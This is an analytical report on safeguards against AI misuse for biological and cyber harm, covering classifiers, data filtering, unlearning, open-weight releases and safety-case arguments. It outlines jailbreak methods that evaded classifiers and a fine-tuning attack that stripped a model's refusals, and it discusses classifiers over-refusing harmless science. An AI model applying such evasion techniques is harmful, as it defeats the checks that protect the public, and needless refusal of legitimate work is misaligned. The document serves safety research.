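Refusals don't fall evenly on users, so an overall rate of one exchange in 2,000 can mean a much higher rate for some of them. As a made-up example, suppose that people who work on pathogens or toxic chemicals account for 1% of exchanges and 80% of refusals. In a hundred million exchanges, they would be refused in 40,000 of their one million, or 4%. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which is consistent with this uneven pattern.

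The 0.05% rate also comes from a single system, which covered CBRN weapons on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer that wants a wider safety margin will refuse far more queries. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries because it judged that the model could give a malicious user significant help. People who wanted a laboratory result or a symptom explained got an answer from a weaker model instead. The company says the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months.

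Some of this friction comes from the subject rather than from poor engineering, because a classifier that reads one exchange can't easily tell legitimate work from an attempt to make something dangerous. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Another is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that came from research on the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

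Removal affects people in many of the same professions, but they have less recourse. Fable users learn that a classifier has redirected their question, and some can apply for access with looser safeguards. A virologist using a filtered model gets no notice that the developer left out the relevant papers, and the gap lasts as long as the model is in use. The model may answer badly, and a student may not notice. Researchers can paste in a paper the model wasn't trained on, but they have to know which paper they need.

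### Repairing a classifier

A developer can fix a classifier that blocks too much or too little without changing the main model. The developer revises the rules, retrains the classifier, and installs the new version on its servers, which updates it for every user.

Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology classifier to redirect fewer harmless requests. Over several weeks, it rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. In August 2026, about two months after launch, it reported that the new version redirected about 85% fewer biology-related requests, though professional research questions still went to a weaker model. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* describes the change as a careful bet. Outsiders can't judge the risk well, because Anthropic says only that the new classifier still "generally" catches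 harmful and dual-use research, without giving a rate.

Its cyber safeguards changed in a similar way. With Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic expected users of its coding tool to see about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of that reduction came from a more accurate classifier, and part came from the company's decision to let the public model search for software vulnerabilities. A developer can change a classifier's policy about as easily as it can correct the classifier's errors.

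The June suspension of Fable 5 is the best-documented case of the second kind of repair. The US government imposed its export controls on 12 June, three days after launch, when it learned of the Amazon researchers' bypass. Moon (2026, *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*) reported that the order cited national security concerns. The order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

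A safeguard failure therefore caused the suspension, although the company disputed how serious the failure was. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (Schenck, 2026) reported the next day that the model was available again worldwide. Anthropic has not published how long it took to retrain the classifier, but the retraining and the government's review were both finished within those 18 days. The new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging than the old one had.

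Compute figures don't include the effect of the outage on customers, who lost Fable 5 for about a fifth of the 84 days between its release and the release of Fable 5.1 on 1 September. A quick technical repair gives limited protection against such outages, because the developer must also satisfy a regulator. Removing the model's skill at finding vulnerabilities would avoid the problem only if the developer could do it without spoiling the model, which is unlikely.

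Retraining doesn't solve every problem either. Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds of attack that exploited the design of the older classifiers. In one, attackers scattered the pieces of a harmful question through a long piece of computer code and told the model to put them back together. In the other, they had the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that a classifier reading only the answer found nothing wrong. The team responded by building the exchange classifier, which changed what the classifier reads and initially raised the running cost by half. This took a research project, which a developer can't promise on short notice.

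Quick repair also depends on someone reporting the flaw, because attackers who keep a jailbreak to themselves can use it until the developer notices. Alongside the redeployment, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, for researchers to submit suspected cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It is also creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and has promised to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. In the month before the launch, it doubled the researchers and engineers working on the cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams. These people are a continuing expense, and may well cost more than the 0.8% of extra computation.

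### Repairing a model with a faulty filter

A training-data filter can miss hazardous documents, or the developer may recognise a hazard only after training. In either case, improving the filter helps only models trained later.

Unlearning is the developer's cheapest option, but it is much weaker than filtering the data before training. Shilov and colleagues measured the difference on their Wikipedia models after trying to remove biology from them. They fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on everything.

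| Method | Fine-tuning steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU, after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Narrow filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Broad filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 million |

Unlearning lasted about a seventh as long under fine-tuning as the methods that act during pretraining. The experiments used small models and measured prediction error, so the absolute amounts are a poor guide to how much fine-tuning would recover a weapons recipe. The ratio still suggests that removing knowledge after training would do much less to stop an attacker who can fine-tune the model. If the model is hosted and users can't fine-tune it, unlearning may be good enough until the next model is ready, and the developer can add a classifier in the meantime.

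The opposite error, removing too much, can be hard to repair, even though the developer still has the deleted documents and can train the model on them. Filtered knowledge is hard to restore, which hinders the developer as well as attackers. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did not fully recover the missing biology from 305 million tokens of specialised papers. Shilov and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning on a subject after pretraining may work less well than including it from the start. A developer that finds it has filtered out too much hepatitis research may therefore have to wait for the next pretraining run to restore all of it.

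Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't repair the copies people have downloaded. The order that took Fable 5 offline would have had little effect on such copies of an open-weight model. The developer can publish a version with a better filter, but anyone who wants the hazardous knowledge can keep the old one.

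## How do developers of both hosted and open-weight models divide their safeguards?

A developer can't recall an open-weight model, so it has to decide on every safeguard before it publishes the weights. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the French company Mistral offer both hosted and open-weight models. OpenAI writes in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that businesses running its open-weight models may need to add their own safeguards to match those on its hosted service. Meta gives similar advice in *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the card for a small open-weight model it released in August 2026.

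A developer can apply more safeguards on its own service. For its hosted model Muse Spark, Meta describes filtered training data, safety training, product guardrails and automated monitoring of live traffic. OpenAI relies on classifiers, abuse detection and access tiers for its hosted models. The table lists what developers have disclosed about their open-weight releases. It includes the Chinese company Moonshot, which publishes the weights of its main models, as a contrast.

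| Open-weight model | Filtering of training data | Safety training | Test by adversarial fine-tuning | Limit on capability or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-oss, August 2025 | CBRN filter, and less biology text | Refusals and resistance to jailbreaks | Yes, for biology and cybersecurity | Delayed for more tests, then released as below OpenAI's "High" risk level |
| Meta Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | None found | Examples of safe behaviour, and rewards for it | None found | Weaker than the hosted Muse Spark |
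| Meta Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Mentioned for the hosted Muse Spark | Extra training for use without guardrails | None found | The stronger Muse Wonder stays hosted |
| Mistral Large 4, October 2026 | None found | Refusal of malicious cyber requests | None found | Hosted for three weeks first |
| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights due by 4 November 2026 | Cyber material removed | None found | None found | A stated aim not to extend the frontier of cyber capability |

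"None found" means that no public statement about a step turned up, though the developer may still have taken it. No statement about unlearning turned up for any of these models. Users can switch off any classifier attached to them.

Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models and keeps Gemini on its own servers. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI write in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that the 2024 reports on Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 estimated potential harm from how often the models refused unsafe prompts. They object that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker would modify.

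### How OpenAI attacked its own model

OpenAI first filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss, reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, a hosted model, and cutting several biology datasets roughly in half. It then trained the model to refuse unsafe requests. In July 2025 it postponed the release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed to run more safety tests, according to TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August.

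Wallace and colleagues had meanwhile played the part of an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is generous, since OpenAI used 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors to train the larger gpt-oss model, which would cost about $4.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour. What keeps the attacker from building a comparable model is therefore probably a lack of expertise more than a lack of money.

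The attack used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers the trainer wants. Rewarding compliance with unsafe requests cut the refusal rate to nearly zero, with little loss on general tests such as GPQA. For biology, the team added questions from WMDP and other public tests, OpenAI's own biology datasets, and laboratory protocols in which another model, o3, had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find. The model could also search the web.

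The team then compared the result with a version of the hosted o3 without refusals and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The o3 version served as an estimate of the most an attacker could get from the hosted model through jailbreaks or by splitting a request into smaller queries.

One test used long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version did worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols. It scored one point above o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and below o3 on the team's other biology tests. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it was about level with o3 on average, and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's model with web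 browsing.

Fine-tuning helped much less in cybersecurity. The team trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles, but its gain on harder, professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools and similar general weaknesses.

OpenAI used these results to answer two questions. The first was whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to its High level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Its internal safety group concluded that an attacker could not. The second was how much the release would add to what people could already download:

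marginal gain = score after the attack − best score of any open-weight model already available

The team found that this gain was small in biology, and probably overestimated it by not fine-tuning the rival models in the same way. The absolute scores may be too low, however, because the training sets were fairly small and the tools simple. The team also didn't try putting back the documents that the CBRN filter had removed, which is the obvious attack on a filtered model.

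To test part of the filtering separately, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with the hosted o4-mini, whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. The two models did about equally well on both general and biology tests, so halving the biology data seems to have had little effect. Casper and colleagues cite this negative result, but it is weak evidence about how well a thorough filter would work, because half of a large body of biology text may still contain most of the important facts many times over. O'Brien's much stricter filters had a larger effect.

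The team acknowledges a weakness in the second question. For example, if each new open-weight model scored two points above the previous best, every developer could call its own contribution small, yet ten releases would add 20 points. A limit on absolute capability is therefore also needed, and OpenAI's first question provides one.

### What developers have done since

Moonshot has gone further than OpenAI in removing cyber skill. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed vulnerability research and other cyber material from two later stages of training. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, K3.1 Pro succeeded on 81.0% of an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures. Nobody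 outside the company has verified the figures.

This is a modest reduction, and the restricted model also beat its own predecessor. If attempts were independent, two tries with the restricted model would succeed 96% of the time (1 − 0.19²), more often than one try with the unrestricted version. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model may fail the same hard task repeatedly. The figures don't show how much of the lost skill an attacker could restore by fine-tuning.

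Mistral relied on refusals and a staged release for Large 4. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 October that the hosted preview was open and the weights were due on 27 October. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the weights appeared on 29 October. The same article reports that Mistral accepts the model could make real attacks easier and says it adapted its safeguards accordingly. Selected partners get a specialised variant.

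Casper and colleagues favour staged release because it lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards while it still controls the model. Mistral's preview was less useful for this because the company kept training the model, so early users tried a weaker version than the one it published. The score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, rose from 28% to 41% between the preview and the published weights.

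Mistral reports that the final version refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. It measured 94% for Moonshot's Kimi K3, 84% for Google's Gemma 4 31B and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so developers that publish mainly open weights differ in how often their models refuse. These differences would matter little to an attacker who trained the refusals away, as OpenAI's team did with gpt-oss. The model's capability matters more in that case. In Mistral's chart of scores for finding, reproducing and patching software flaws, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash reached 57% and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reached 56%, both ahead of Mistral's 51%.

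Meta's approach has changed the most. In 2024 Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* criticised the company for promoting a safety layer for Llama that users had to choose to install. Unlike Meta's earlier models, Muse Spark launched in April without published weights, Fortune (2026) reported. Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October, and The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* describes extra safety training meant to make the model harder to misuse when it runs without external guardrails.

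Meta tested the smaller Muse Glimmer directly for chemical and biological knowledge. It inferred the cyber risk from the model's weaker general performance than Muse Spark, which Meta had rated moderate or lower. That inference is reasonable for the model as published, but less reliable for a version fine-tuned for hacking. OpenAI's small gains from cyber training are somewhat reassuring on this point.

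### A principle or a matter of enforcement?

A developer that divided its safeguards in a principled way would filter training data most heavily for open models, where classifiers can't help. OpenAI's decision to cut biology data for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini fits this reasoning, as does Moonshot's removal of cyber material.

Most of the disclosed choices seem to depend on what each developer can enforce. OpenAI's CBRN filter came from a hosted model. For their open releases, Meta and Mistral describe extra safety training or better refusals, which are among the easiest safeguards to remove by fine-tuning. No developer in the table reports a filter for an open model as thorough as the one O'Brien's team built with far fewer resources. These developers seem to keep the safeguards they already use, except those that need a server, and strengthen some of the rest.

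Holding back the strongest model is the best safeguard against an attacker who wants the weights. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang gave security and performance as reasons for generally not opening its most advanced technology. Keeping a model private also protects revenue, so the decision is poor evidence of how much Meta worries about misuse. Moonshot's motives are similarly mixed, since it announced its restrictions the week after China proposed export controls on AI tools for malware and vulnerability discovery.

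Moonshot's stated aim not to publish weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" is also a looser limit than it sounds. If that frontier includes hosted models, a company could meet the limit by publishing a model almost as capable as the best hosted one, even though the hosted model's developer may use classifiers and identity checks to restrict access to that model's full cyber skills. OpenAI's comparison with other open-weight models avoids this problem, because attackers can already download and modify those models.

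### What an open model does to hosted safeguards

An open-weight model limits how much harm a hosted model's safeguards can prevent. For a given attacker and task, and leaving aside any use of the two models together,

most a hosted safeguard can prevent = P(success with the unguarded hosted model) − P(success with the best open-weight model, after modification)

In a hypothetical case, an attacker succeeds 15% of the time with the unguarded hosted model and 12% of the time with a modified open-weight one. A perfect classifier on the hosted model lowers the attacker's chance of success by only three percentage points, because the attacker can switch to the open-weight model. If that model becomes as useful for the task as the hosted one, the classifier no longer lowers the attacker's chance, though it may still do so on other tasks.

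Meta's Muse Glimmer card and *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* give scores that allow a rough comparison. The first three tests come from SecureBio.

| Model | Release | Virology troubleshooting | Human pathogens | Molecular biology | WMDP-Bio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Open | 37.0% | 52.3% | 41.5% | 86.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 43.5% | 54.0% | 50.6% | 85.9% |
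| Kimi K3 | Open | 48.0% | 59.6% | 58.9% | 89.1% |
| Muse Spark | Hosted | 49.7% | 55.7% | 54.4% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Hosted | 49.5% | 63.0% | 51.9% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hosted | 46.9% | 64.3% | 48.0% | 90.1% |

Kimi K3 scored about as well as the three hosted models, and Gemma came within four points of Gemini on virology troubleshooting. The two documents may have used different test settings, and any refusals would lower a model's score. The hosted models are also no longer their developers' best. Even so, classifiers that blocked this kind of question on those hosted models would withhold little that an attacker couldn't get from Kimi K3.

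These developers' models score far higher on WMDP-Bio than O'Brien's filtered models, so probably none of the developers filtered out the biology the benchmark covers as thoroughly as O'Brien did.

Meta built Muse Glimmer by distilling Muse Spark, which means training a smaller model to imitate it. Glimmer scores almost as high as Muse Spark on WMDP-Bio but about 13 points lower on virology troubleshooting, so it seems to have kept more of the facts than of the practical skill. A developer that distils an open model from a hosted one therefore has to check what hazardous knowledge carries over, because the hosted model's classifiers will not screen the open model's answers. The developer could filter the hosted model's answers before training on them, much as it would filter web text.

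The formula leaves out attacks that use both models, such as splitting a hazardous question into harmless-looking ones or training the open model on the hosted model's harmless answers. These attacks work better with a stronger open model, until that model can produce the hazardous answers without the hosted one.

Releasing a model's weights some time after its hosted launch can preserve some of the value of the hosted safeguards. Meta released Muse Spark Open about six months after it launched the hosted Muse Spark, and during that time it could observe misuse and block accounts. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) describes the open model as based on version 1.2 of the hosted one. An attacker can now download much of the same capability, so the hosted model's guardrails mainly limit misuse of capabilities that the open version lacks.

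## What can a safety argument claim for each approach?

OpenAI published gpt-oss after its internal safety group concluded that an attacker could not fine-tune the model up to the High risk level. That reasoning was a rough safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers keep them up to date from the start of development until they decommission the system. Writing out the argument makes it easier to find the premise most likely to fail.

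### Which kind of argument each approach supports

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that AI is safe into four kinds. An inability argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if anyone could download it and remove its restrictions. A control argument is that the model could not cause one given the measures around it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause one but reliably behaves as intended. A deference argument relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

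A classifier gate supports a control argument, which also requires the developer to keep the weights secure. Refusal training fits better under a trustworthiness argument, since it changes what the model is disposed to do.

Removal is harder to classify. Clymer and colleagues count data filtering and unlearning as control measures. They describe a developer who erases dangerous facts, keeps testing whether the model has relearned them, and erases them again if it has. They rate such an argument as moderately strong at best, partly because a model could get around its restrictions by persuading people to help it, which requires no specialized knowledge.

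That objection matters less when the concern is a person seeking a weapon recipe. If a filtered model can't help that person even after they modify it, the developer has an inability argument, whatever caused the inability. An argument that relies on the developer repeating its checks is a control argument, which a developer can't use after publishing the weights.

### Arguing that the model cannot help

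*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber skills. The developer first describes specific threats, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert wants to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, and the model must not raise that person's performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Testers then choose safe proxy tasks, such as hacking puzzles, and set the pass mark by estimating how well people at each skill level would do. The template also lists "defeaters", the known ways in which each step could fail.

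Adapted to a model trained without hazardous virology, the argument would go like this:

1. The tests cover the easiest ways in which the model could help an attacker.
2. A model that fails the tests could not give that help.
3. The testers got as much out of the model as a real attacker could.
4. The capability will not return through fine-tuning, text in the prompt or tools.
5. The model therefore adds no unacceptable risk, even without other safeguards.

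Goemans and colleagues focus on the easiest threats because a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. This is reasonable for a model that is weak all round, but a filtered model has uneven abilities. It might fail a basic virology quiz and still be good at analysing a difficult paper or working out why an experiment failed, so its developer would have to test those abilities separately.

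The second premise depends heavily on the choice of questions. Clymer and colleagues (2024) give scoring above 50% on questions related to bioweapon development as an example of a proxy task. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored above 50% on the full WMDP-Bio benchmark, but 43% after they removed the questions that models could guess from the answer options. By that standard, whether the model counted as dangerous would depend on which version of the test was used. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on, and suggest that outsiders check the selection.

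The most demanding standard for the third premise is to test the model with the best known prompts and tools such as a web browser, and to fine-tune it until further effort brings little improvement. Few developers of open-weight models have published such evidence. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

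Fine-tuning is also an ambiguous test of a filtered model, because the examples that bring out hidden abilities may also teach the model the missing subject. The tester therefore has to decide how much a real attacker could teach the model, which is already the question in the fourth premise.

### Why missing knowledge doesn't settle the fourth premise

Rosati and colleagues showed that measuring how little hazardous information the weights contain is not enough to calculate how long an attacker would need, partly because the attacker can rescale the weights without changing the model's answers.

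Their experiment, in which a tiny language model had to tell news stories apart, also shows that a model's lack of knowledge is an unreliable guide to how slowly it will learn. A version that had never trained on the task learned it in about 75 steps, while a version that had learned the task and then unlearned it took about 252. A randomly initialised model had not learned it after 1,000 steps. The comparison isn't clean, because the version that had never trained on the task was also worse at the tasks the unlearned one was meant to keep. Still, in this experiment, a model that had never had the knowledge was not slower to learn it than one that had unlearned it.

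Rosati and colleagues distinguish a guarantee against one specified attack from a guarantee against a whole family of attacks. O'Brien's fine-tuning attack is evidence for the first kind of guarantee, so a developer who cites it has to argue that real attackers will not do better.

Money is unlikely to stop a novice. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attack as long as O'Brien's costs between $50 and $170, so a novice with close to $30,000 could afford well over a hundred attempts. The safety argument would have to rest on how hard it is to find good training text.

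The fourth premise is doubtful even without fine-tuning, because filtered models can use hazardous text in the prompt. The claim that this adds little for someone who already has the text is about uplift, so it needs evidence from people using the model. Goemans and colleagues identify the lack of such evidence as a gap in current inability arguments.

### Arguing that the safeguards will hold

Clymer and colleagues' 2025 paper starts where the inability argument has failed. The hypothetical developer already knows that its model could help novices cause large-scale harm, and protects it with refusal training, classifiers, identity checks and account bans. In condensed form, its argument is:

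1. The model is dangerous only because it could help novices along one known route to harm.
2. Red-teamers measured the effort needed to get hazardous requests answered, and a novice would need at least as much.
3. The developer has not underestimated how many people will try, how long they will persist, or how much damage a success would do.
4. The developer will notice if the safeguards weaken, and will correct the problem before the risk passes a set limit.
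5. The safeguards will stay in place, so nobody will steal the weights and run the model without them.
6. The risk therefore stays below the limit.

For the second premise, testers work through a list of hazardous requests and record how long each takes. The developer pays them well for successes and gives them at least the resources a novice would have. When an account would have been banned, the developer tells the tester and adds time to their score, because an actual ban would interrupt the search for jailbreaks. A separate team measures how hard it is to get a new account.

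The developer then converts time into risk:

risk per year = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after t days of work. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. The safeguards enter by slowing everyone down:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

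An attacker with the unguarded model makes Q requests a day, so r requests take r/Q days. Safeguards add E(r) days to that time, and the attacker then has the same chance of success as without them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker needs answers to 50 requests and makes five a day. This takes 10 days with the unguarded model, or 30 if getting past the safeguards adds 20 days. Suppose also that 20 people try each year and all give up after 30 days. Their chance of success by then is 0.1% with no model and 1% with the unguarded model. With the guarded model, it is the same as their chance after 10 days with the unguarded model, say 0.3%.

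| | Chance of success per attempt | Expected successes per year | Increase over no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.1% | 0.02 | – |
| Unguarded model | 1% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Guarded model | 0.3% | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The developer multiplies the last figure by the damage per success and compares the result with its limit.

Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative limit because they thought a number would suggest more rigour than current methods can support. Clymer and colleagues accept that their model is a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but consider it better than no model. Both positions are defensible. The model is useful for finding which assumption matters most, but the number of people who will try to make a weapon in a given year is an expert's guess, and the final figure can't be more reliable than that guess.

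### The attacks nobody tried

Red-teaming can't rule out attacks better than the ones it finds, and a public product attracts far more effort than a test. Bounty participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's final classifier system without finding a single jailbreak that got half-detailed answers to all eight questions. If participants found such jailbreaks at a constant rate, that result would still be compatible with one about every 580 hours, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a thousand equally skilled users spending ten hours each could find about 17. Most users are less skilled than the bounty participants, but a few are more skilled.

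Clymer and colleagues propose that developers keep testing after release. Their hypothetical developer pays for reported jailbreaks, buys them on black markets when the price is low enough for a novice, and retrains its safeguards every 24 hours. They also simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless, to see how long the developer would have to respond. With their example settings, the risk took three months to reach the acceptable limit, because weapons projects are slow. They therefore allow the developer one month to fix the problem or restrict access.

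Anthropic finished repairing Fable 5 within 18 days, well inside the three-month allowance. But if an attacker kept a jailbreak private, the three months would start before the developer knew about it.

The 2025 argument also has acknowledged limits. It suits a harm that takes weeks of work and many requests. If someone could do serious damage within days, a one-month allowance would be far too long. Cybersecurity is also difficult because it has so many routes to harm that no list of test requests is likely to cover them all. The argument also assumes that attackers ask a guarded model the same questions in the same order as an unguarded one, which isn't true of people who split their requests into harmless-looking pieces. The estimate covers this tactic only if red-teamers think of it and use it as well as an attacker would.

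### How each argument ages

Better attacks weaken both arguments, but a developer that hosts its model can respond by retraining a classifier, rerunning the capability tests or withdrawing the model. Goemans and colleagues want the developer to commit in advance to procedures for revising the argument and for taking the model offline, though they note that a company has strong commercial reasons not to take it offline. Neither procedure helps much once people have downloaded an open-weight model, so they think its safety case needs more foresight from the start. That would mean testing against the fine-tuning methods and tools the developer expects in later years, with a wide margin for error.

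The inability argument mostly gets weaker as a model gains tools and general ability. Clymer and colleagues (2024) rate inability arguments as the least suited to very capable models, because a system able to do half of all economically valuable intellectual work would probably have some dangerous skills too. They still rate unlearning highly on the same scale, arguing that some plans are impossible without particular facts, however capable the model is. The high rating for unlearning is less convincing when the model could look up or derive the missing facts.

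Inability claims can quickly become outdated. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. On 7 August, after evaluations over the previous few days, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it classified Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level.

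A developer's safety argument can become easier to make because a rival model has made the world more dangerous. In the invented example above, suppose that an open-weight model raises a novice's chance of success without the guarded hosted model from 0.1% to 0.3%. The expected number of successes without the hosted model then triples, from 0.02 to 0.06 a year, and the number that the hosted model adds falls from 0.04 to zero. The argument for a filtered model also becomes easier to make once an attacker can download a comparable unfiltered one.

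### What current frameworks ask for

Anthropic cited a similar problem as its reason for rewriting its safety policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the industry, and argues that a careful developer who paused while others continued could leave the world less safe.

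Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and the higher CB-2. For models above CB-1, it promises classifiers at least as robust as its first constitutional classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, and continued red-teaming and bug bounties. Its recommendation for the industry is more like a safety case. Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that neither using the product nor stealing the weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For models above CB-2, the argument should also cover well-resourced groups.

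Neither entry mentions filtering training data or unlearning. Classifiers can support the part of the argument about product use, and Anthropic relies on security measures for the part about theft. A filtered model could support both parts if the filtering was good enough. Anthropic also wants its internal testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined, which bears on the weak premise of the classifier argument. The policy attaches that goal to a later threshold, at which models automate AI research.

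Under its framework, OpenAI in effect relies on a model's inability while the model is below the capability thresholds, and on safeguards once it reaches them. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as the ability to open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that a High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and that a Critical one also needs them during development.

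The second requirement changes which safeguards are relevant, because a classifier on a public product can't reduce the risk from a model the company is still training and testing internally. After the evidence about Astra, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described work on monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. Removing a capability would in principle protect at those stages too, but developers find removal hardest in cybersecurity.

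The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security, which covers the most capable models, gives examples of suitable mitigations, including filtering training data, monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse some requests, and giving access in stages. The code doesn't rank these, but it calls for mitigations that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, and for developers to consider how they release the model. A developer that publishes its model's weights could hardly meet those requirements with a classifier alone. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the code and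 California's law on frontier AI, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of those practices.
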